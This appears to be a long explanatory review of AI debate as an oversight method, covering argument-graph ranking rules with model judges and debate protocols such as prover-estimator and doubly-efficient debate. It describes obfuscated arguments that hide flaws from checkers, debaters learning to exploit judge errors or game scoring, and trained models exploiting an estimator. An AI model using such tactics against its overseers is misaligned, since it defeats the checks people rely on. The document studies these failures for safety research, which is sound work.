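new sⱼ = (1 − γ)sⱼ + γ × (1 + β Σₖ Dₖⱼsₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ Wᵢⱼsᵢ)

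Defenders raise the top of the fraction and attackers raise the bottom. The numbers α and β set how much attack and defence count, and γ sets how far the scores move at each step. The main experiments used α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9.

In the kettle case, let a be the argument that the return was in time, b the objection that 32 days had passed since the order, and c the clause that starts the period on delivery. Suppose c attacks b and b attacks a, both with strength 1, and there are no other attacks. Once the scores have settled, γ no longer matters:

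- c has no attackers or defenders, so it scores 1.
- b has one attacker, so it scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.
- a has the attacker b and the defender c, so it scores (1 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.07.

Misra and colleagues prove that the scores always settle on a single result if α and β are small enough. The limit for α is 1/(4w), where w is the largest total attack on any argument, and the limit for β is the same fraction with the largest total defence. The experiments used values far above these limits. In one debate, the argument for search warrants had ten attackers with an average strength of 0.422, according to GPT-5.2's scores, so the limit for α was about 0.06. Scores can also settle above the limits, as they do in a published four-argument example, but the theorem doesn't rule out that different starting scores would then lead to different rankings. The calculation is still repeatable,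 because the program always starts from 1.

### Should a defended argument beat one that nobody attacked?

In the example, the defended argument a outranks c, which nobody attacked, and scores more than the 1 it would have had without any objections. Under DF-QuAD, a defence can at most return an argument to its base score.

Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, compared six ways of ranking arguments by the attacks between them. All six rank an argument with no attackers above every argument that is attacked. They consider this principle, called void precedence, necessary. They also show that it is incompatible with another attractive principle, that any argument should rank higher after an objection to it is added along with a refutation of that objection.

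One reason to reward the defended argument is that it has survived a challenge, whereas an argument without attackers may be one that nobody bothered to answer. But a debater who knew the rule could exploit it by planting crude objections to its own argument and then refuting them. If c refuted five objections like b, a would rise to (1 + 0.6 × 5) / (1 + 0.5 × 5) ≈ 1.14.

The reward also makes the ranking less contestable. If a user decides that b's attack on a is stronger than the judge rated it and raises it from 0.5 to 1, the score of a goes up from 1.04 to 1.07. Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an attack on an argument can't raise that argument's score.

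A smaller β avoids the problem in this example. With β = 0.25, the default in the team's printed code, a scores 0.83 and stays below c. This also fits the team's standard better, since its tests on artificial graphs treat ranking an unattacked argument below an attacked one as an error. Agreement between judges doesn't help in choosing β. With β = 0.25 and a smaller γ, tau was within 0.0005 of its value in the main setting, so judges can agree equally well under rules that rank different arguments first.

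People seem to lean towards the unattacked argument. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, had 1,048 people rate chains like this one. In one version, the first argument is that it won't rain today, the second points to the clouds, and the third replies that clouds of that type bring no rain. Between 44% and 70% of each group followed void precedence. Only 10% to 17% gave the full order that the researchers counted as rational, with the third argument at least as strong as the first and the first stronger than the second. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, found that an argument regains some but not all of its credibility when someone refutes its attacker. These results fit a small β better than a large one, although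 how people rate arguments doesn't settle how they should rate them.

### What the judges agree about

Misra and colleagues' rule measures what they call structural sufficiency. In the simple yes-or-no version, an argument is structurally sufficient if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked. An argument that nobody attacks also qualifies. Truth, style and objections that nobody raised don't count.

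Under the yes-or-no form, a reply still counts after someone has refuted it. If a fourth argument shows that the delivery clause comes from outdated terms, a remains structurally sufficient, because c still attacks b. The numerical rule handles this better because a weakened defender counts for less. The score of a drops from 1.07 to 0.63, and the score of b rises to 1.07.

This interplay of attack and defence made little difference in the actual debates. The rule's rankings correlated at about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so ranking the arguments from least to most attacked would have given nearly the same order. The direct rankings were almost unrelated to that total. The judges' agreement is therefore mostly about which arguments are contradicted least.

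An argument may meet little contradiction because it avoids the question. In a pool debate on giving young people's votes extra weight, one argument claims that blockchain voting platforms could handle such a system securely, but doesn't address whether young people's votes should count for more. The rule placed it in the top three for all six judges, who had ranked it between 17th and 39th out of 40 when they judged directly. The argument seems to have risen because it was beside the point, though Misra and colleagues interpret its new rank as reflecting its position in the debate.

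The attack scores partly match human editors' pairings of arguments. The team tested them on 12 pages from iDebate, a website where editors pair each point with a counterpoint. The counterpoint scored an average of 0.756 against its own point, compared with 0.382 for the other arguments on the page. It was among the five strongest attackers for 67% of the points, but the strongest for only 23%.

Misra and colleagues also checked whether the rule's scores predict which side people find more convincing. In 6,967 debates with audience votes, the side with the higher total score won the vote about half the time, and the correlation between the score difference and the margin of the vote was −0.009. This may mean that the rule usefully separates the structure of a debate from its rhetoric. They suggest using it alongside measures of persuasiveness to flag arguments that appeal to readers but are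 poorly defended.

The other reading is that the judges agree about something that has little to do with an argument's merit. If all six judges ranked arguments by word count, tau would be 1, and the ranking wouldn't follow human votes closely either. The convincingness test doesn't show which reading is right, because it didn't use the six judges. Its attack scores came from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained to detect contradictions between sentences. A poor graph would also have produced results near chance. Always predicting a win for the side opposing the motion would have been right 59% of the time. The blockchain example favours the second reading, but a fair test would need people to rate how well each argument holds up against the objections, separately from how persuasive it is. The team lists such studies as future work.

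### How judges can agree on a wrong result

The rule can go wrong even when every judge scores the pairs sensibly. Suppose Debater B falsely writes that the shop's terms count the 30 days from the order. A never replies, and A's argument doesn't mention the terms. All six judges could reasonably score B's argument 1 as an attack on A's, and A's argument 0 as an attack on B's. The judges would then agree perfectly, and the rule would give B's argument a score of 1 and A's a score of 0.5.

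The instructions tell judges to rate how strongly one argument undermines another, not whether the attacking argument is true. The rule has no base score that someone could lower for a false statement. A user who knows the real terms could add the delivery clause as a third argument, and A's argument would then rank highest again.

Judges can also agree on a wrong assessment when they score a text directly. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, compared six models that scored debate turns on whether they were informative enough, well founded, relevant and clear. The models' scores correlated strongly, especially between models from the same developer (0.844 on average for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). But when they judged whether a turn was well founded, their F1 scores against the official human labels were only 0.21 to 0.29. A crude baseline that found every well-founded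 turn, but had a precision of only 0.24, reached 0.38.

In one exchange, a simulated user argued that the Earth is not flat, and the debating model agreed although it was supposed to argue back. All six judges passed the response on all four criteria, but the human annotators failed it on all four because it argued for the wrong side. Miyaguchi and Johnston add that the criteria are broad, so judges may be agreeing that a response sounds plausible without checking the same things.

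### Can a model find the formula's ranking by reading?

If a model could work out the attacks while reading a debate, nobody would need to collect hundreds of pair scores. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using debates whose attacks and supports people had already marked. The debates were the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 online debates with an average of 13. The researchers gave every argument a base score of 0.5 and used QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, to compute a ranking from the graph of attacks and supports. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order.

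With a plain instruction, the models' rankings were almost unrelated to the formula's, with an average tau of 0.09 on the online debates and 0.08 on the play. Adding three worked examples that reasoned through the attacks and supports raised tau to 0.42 on the online debates and 0.26 on the play. Agreement was lower on longer debates. With the same examples, tau was 0.35 for the play's shortest act and 0.25 and 0.19 for the other two.

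The order of the arguments also affected the model's rankings, although it makes no difference to the formula. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled each debate in five ways, leaving the attacks and supports unchanged, and gave the shuffled versions to Llama 3 70B. With the worked examples, its tau fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on the online debates and from 0.25 to 0.14 on the play. The model had evidently relied on the order of the conversation to work out who was answering whom.

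These low figures don't all count against the models, because the instructions asked the models to consider each argument's logical strength as well as its connections, while the formula used only the connections. In a debate about random breath tests, four of the eight arguments have no attackers or supporters, so the formula scores them all at 0.5. A careful reader could well prefer the one that cites a review by the European Transport Safety Council to the one that simply asserts that most drunk drivers are caught in other ways.

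Sanayei and colleagues also had the models write out the graph before ranking. With the three worked examples, the F1 score for finding the right connections was 0.71 on the online debates and 0.56 on the play. A developer could apply a formula to such a graph instead of relying on the model's ranking, but even on the shorter online debates, roughly three in ten connections would be wrong or missing.

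## Can a debate be narrowed to one claim that a judge can check?

A formula needs a graph of the whole debate, and language models still miss or invent many of the connections in that graph. Recursive debate needs only one path through the argument. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater splits the disputed claim again. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for a judge to check, and the judge's ruling on that claim settles the debate.

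*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second model objects that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the servers run and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

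### How a limited judge can settle a huge question

Papers on these protocols usually call the debater who defends an answer Alice and the opponent Bob. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 how the two could settle a dispute over the number of primes in a huge range. In a small version of this dispute, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven.

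Alice says there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then splits that range, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 12 to 15. After two more splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob.

A false total must have at least one false part, because true parts would add up to the true total. So if Bob always picks a false part, Alice is left with a false claim about a single number. Four choices are enough to narrow 16 numbers to one, and each further choice doubles the range, so 30 choices cover about a billion numbers. The judge adds pairs of numbers and tests one number at the end, but never counts the primes.

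Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which problems a debate lets a judge settle. A judge working alone can settle only the problems it can solve in a reasonable time. If a model proposes a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With a debate and the best possible play on both sides, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. This class includes working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

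The best possible play is hard to achieve. To choose correctly in the dispute over primes, Bob must know the true count for each half, which is nearly as hard as answering the original question. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in the class.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The judge in the dispute over primes applies a mathematical test. Other debates end in a vaguer question, such as whether a clause is clear or a study has an obvious flaw. Theorists represent such rulings by an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle for human judgment and for other outside information, such as search results. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, so only the judge's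 questions take up human time.

The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. In classical interactive proofs, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But these methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation, and they fail in general when some of its steps are answers from a black box. A second debater solves this problem by pointing to one answer it considers wrong, and the judge then checks only that answer with the oracle.

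### When neither debater can find the mistake

Recursive debate fails if Alice can hide a mistake from Bob, and she can do this without knowing where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss an example in the prover-estimator paper where x is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find them in a reasonable time.

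Alice still says that x is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. If he picks one at random, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument broken into steps so that neither debater can feasibly find the faulty step. Bob could present the proof that the fast test works, but Alice could reply that it must contain a mistake and that she doesn't know where either. The judge then has two long arguments, each alleged to contain a hidden flaw. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, those steps will probably all be correct.

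The problem also arises outside number theory. In 2020, people who tried out structured debates on physics questions found that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument for a wrong answer. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the mistakes.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step, and the judge rules on that step alone. In the kettle case, Alice might write:

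1. The buyer received the kettle on 6 March.
2. The buyer sent it back on 4 April.
3. That is 29 days later.
4. The shop's terms start the 30 days on delivery.
5. The return was therefore in time.

If Bob disputes step 4, the judge reads only the clause. Bob can check every step himself in the time he has, so Alice can't hide a mistake from him.

Doubly-efficient debate is named for its limits on both the debaters' work and the judge's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than the problem requires, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. If people's answers to a question vary, Alice predicts the probability of a "yes", and Bob can challenge her figure. If he does, the judge tests it by asking the question several times.

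Narrowing the debate could make it affordable to train a model to write contracts, because a person would rate a few sentences instead of the whole document. After training, developers would trust Alice's output unless Bob pointed out a flaw, and no person would judge the debate.

The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this line of research, explains that a model may solve a problem by shortcuts that no person can follow, while a solution written in steps a person can follow is too long to write out. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and a person could judge each only after Alice expanded it into 1,000 smaller ones. The full version would have a million steps. With recursion, Alice would write the first 1,000 and expand only the one that Bob disputes, for 2,000 in total. But Bob may be unable to tell which of the first 1,000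 steps is false, so the problem of hidden mistakes returns.

The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. He would give her a similar problem in which he has planted a solution. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask her which ranges contain them. If she can't answer, she has no good reason to claim she knows x has no factors. The approach works for some kinds of problems and fails for others.

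### Probabilities instead of a choice

Prover-estimator debate (June 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the false part. Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim. Alice gains if Bob's estimates in the next round conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's estimates.

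Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it is very small.

An honest Alice does better. If Bob doubts a true claim, she can follow his doubts to narrower claims until he contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. The possible reward grows each round, so this final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

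However, Alice's argument must be stable. A split is ρ-stable if changing each correct sub-answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If a split is unstable, Bob can doubt the conclusion strongly while doubting each part only a little, so Alice has no large error to point to and may lose even when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because false claims still lose on average, even in unstable arguments. In the software example, Alice would have to supply enough tests that her case still holds if any one of them turns out to be uninformative.

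The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version has the repaired proof.

Bob's task is still demanding because he must assign a probability to every combination of answers. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good Bob exists for each Alice. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, so developers can't use it to train him. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice can still give some wrong answers undetected.

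In theory, a developer using prover-estimator debate could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded, because failure would keep that reward below a known threshold. This works only if Bob plays well and the final rulings are right. Training on a judge's votes did not offer this check. In DeepMind's baseline runs, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and only an answer key revealed the drop in accuracy.

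### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too delicately on the parts, in which case she loses at once, or draw one part at random for the next round.

In their example, Alice claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She therefore needs 50, and she says that 66 qualify. If her claim is false, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. If Bob draws one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false entry. Li and colleagues use fractions of all the papers, dividing one-sixth by two-thirds, and get 1/4.

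If Alice says that exactly 50 papers qualify, one false entry overturns her majority. Checking one entry at random might find the error only once in 50 attempts. Bob may therefore object that the claim is too sensitive to a single error.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how delicate such a claim is. Give each of Alice's answers a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Any set of answers whose reversal would overturn her conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

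ρ = min Σ tᵢ

With 66 papers, every such set contains at least 17, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob draws each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers have a total weight of at least 1, so he draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

| Papers that Alice says qualify | False entries needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of drawing a false entry |
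|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 50.0 | 2% |

The designers choose the limit on sensitivity in advance. With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. If 60 qualify, her claim is true, but she loses unless she can argue for it another way.

The question of whether a paper is correct may still be too large for the judge, so Alice has to split it again. After three rounds with a sensitivity of at most 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of reaching a false final claim. To check every branch, the judge would have to rule on 99³ = 970,299 final claims. The debaters can instead repeat the protocol with new random draws, and about 190 repetitions give at least a 95% chance of catching the lie.

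The saving disappears if every part must be true for the conclusion to hold, because the sensitivity then equals the number of parts. In the dispute over primes, each split has two parts and a sensitivity of 2, so after 30 rounds Bob's guaranteed chance is 1 in 2³⁰, no better than testing one of the billion numbers at random. Mathematical proofs have the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that proof-checking software could handle mathematical steps, leaving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

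### What the protocol guarantees, and why it is hard to beat

Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins every time, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all the sub-claims and keep each split within the limit. If her original claim is false, then whatever strategy she uses, she loses each run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Both guarantees hold for each individual question. Bob only needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on the parts, not which part is false or how she plays.

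They also prove a matching lower bound. Suppose every split has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different. A checker that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must ask the oracle at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and a 10% error rate, that is at least 52 questions. The count includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting the human ruling, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate. In the example, its judge would need only one ruling, but its Bob would have to go through all 970,299 final claims.

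The bound applies only while human judgment remains a black box, meaning that no one can read the "code" behind it. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do so.

A second debater may be unnecessary if an argument can tolerate some wrong answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. In their alternative, a single untrusted model proves the result of a computation to a verifier, who spot-checks the oracle's answers. This works if the result stays the same when a small share of those answers is wrong, a condition that implies low sensitivity. The method also requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can work out her splits during the debate.

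### How much of the debate must the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues measure the judge's effort in bits, the zeros and ones that make up a digital text. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. They show that this number can be very small.

Cross-examination can narrow a debate about a computation to one step that a judge can check. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step, and her opponent, Bob, names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step's number, result and two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the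 input's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input, but the number can be higher. If checking the debate takes a trillion steps, cross-examination still requires reading only about 43 bits.

But the measure doesn't count the debaters' work. Alice's transcript may be enormous, and the theorem assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Reading a bit is also much simpler than the task of a human who must rule on whether a clause is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few checks, and what happens when the judge is itself a language model.

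### When the final ruling is wrong

The theorems assume that the judge rules reliably at the end points, but neural judges make many mistakes. Suppose a judge errs at random in 1% of its final rulings, and the debaters run the 99-paper protocol 190 times. An honest Alice then has an 85% chance of losing at least once, so a single loss no longer proves that she lied.

A developer could instead compare how often she loses. With this judge, an honest Alice would lose 1% of the runs, and a lying Alice whom Bob catches at the guaranteed minimum rate would lose about 2.5%. If the judge errs in 10% of its rulings, the figures are 10% and 11.25%, and telling them apart would take thousands of runs.

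Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because repeating the judgment doesn't average them out and debaters can learn to exploit them. If a judge always misreads clauses about sale items, a debater trained to win may learn to split its claims so that the last one, which the judge checks, is about such a clause.

In one proposed defence, the developers assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but they don't know which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that size and change the judge's answers to them. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any such changes. It is less clear what happens when their computing power is limited.

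The developers must also decide which questions to count when measuring the share that the judge gets wrong. Clauses about sale items might come up in 1% of ordinary disputes but at the end of half the debates between trained models. A judge that always gets those clauses wrong, but makes no other errors, would be wrong 1% of the time in ordinary use and half the time in the debates. Developers can see which questions their trained debaters end up asking. They could have teams of experts examine a sample of these questions at length to estimate the judge's error rate, but even the experts may share a bias.

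### Agreeing on how to split a claim

Everyone must also agree in advance on how the parts determine the conclusion. In the example from Li and colleagues, the conclusion is accepted if a majority of published papers support it. If journals tend to reject studies with the opposite result, most published papers could be correct and the conclusion still false, and Bob could check every paper without discovering this.

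In the kettle case, the debaters disagree about the rule itself. If they had to accept at the start that a return is on time when made within 30 days of delivery, Debater B would lose before arguing that the period begins with the confirmation email. Li and colleagues require a rule simple enough for people to verify, and Alice loses if she proposes a split that the rule doesn't allow. But someone still has to judge whether the rule is right, much as the designer of an argument graph has to choose a formula.

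A neural judge's final ruling is still opaque, even though the question is smaller. Narrowing the debate helps a great deal when the last claim concerns a delivery date or a software version, because anyone can look up the answer and overrule the judge. It helps much less when the last claim is that a study has no serious flaw. Even a correct final ruling may be weak evidence about the original claim. In the 99-paper example, a lying Alice could win as many as 63 out of 64 debates because Bob happened to draw true parts.

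In principle, cross-examination could also cover the judge's calculation, since a neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps. One model could write out the result of each step, and another could point to one that is wrong. This would show whether the judge had produced the ruling, which a developer can already check by running the judge again. It would not show whether the ruling was right.

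### Trials with language models

Researchers have rarely run these protocols with language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models for prover-estimator debate. The models didn't settle into the honest play that the theory describes. Some learned crude strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others ended up exchanging no useful information.

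Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives don't guarantee that training will find the right behaviour. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that Bob responds well to Alice but doesn't include a practical method for training him to do so. But a developer would need such a Bob, so the failure is a serious problem in practice.

The protocol from Li and colleagues may be easier to train because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and Bob only has to calculate the weights and draw a part at random. The calculation is easy for a majority vote, where all supporting papers count equally, but could be much harder for a complicated rule with many parts. No published experiment appears to have tested the protocol with language models. Li and colleagues point to a related method in large-scale mathematical training, where one model criticises a proof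 and another criticises the criticism.

A convincing trial would need questions that let a dishonest debater build an obfuscated argument. If the opponent can easily find every mistake, ordinary recursive debate would work too, and the trial couldn't show whether the newer rules help.
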